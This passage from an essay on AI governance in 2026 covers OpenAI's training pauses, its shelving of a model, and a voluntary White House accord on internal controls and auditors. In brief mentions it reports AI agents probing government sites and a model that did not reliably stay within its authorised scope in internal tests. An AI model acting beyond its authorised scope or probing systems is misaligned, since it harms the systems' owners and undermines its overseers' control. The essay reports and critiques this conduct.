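The incidents are stronger evidence about smaller dangers than about extinction, and the developers didn't need an estimate of extinction risk to respond to them. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of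 its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Industry leaders disagreed about whether to control the pace of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that it needed controlling. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

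On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. These measures come close to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, because an auditor who prevents the next break-in is useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible. But companies can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. OpenAI's condition for resuming training also depends on the company's own confidence. Like the swine flu programme, it has no trigger fixed in advance that outsiders could check.
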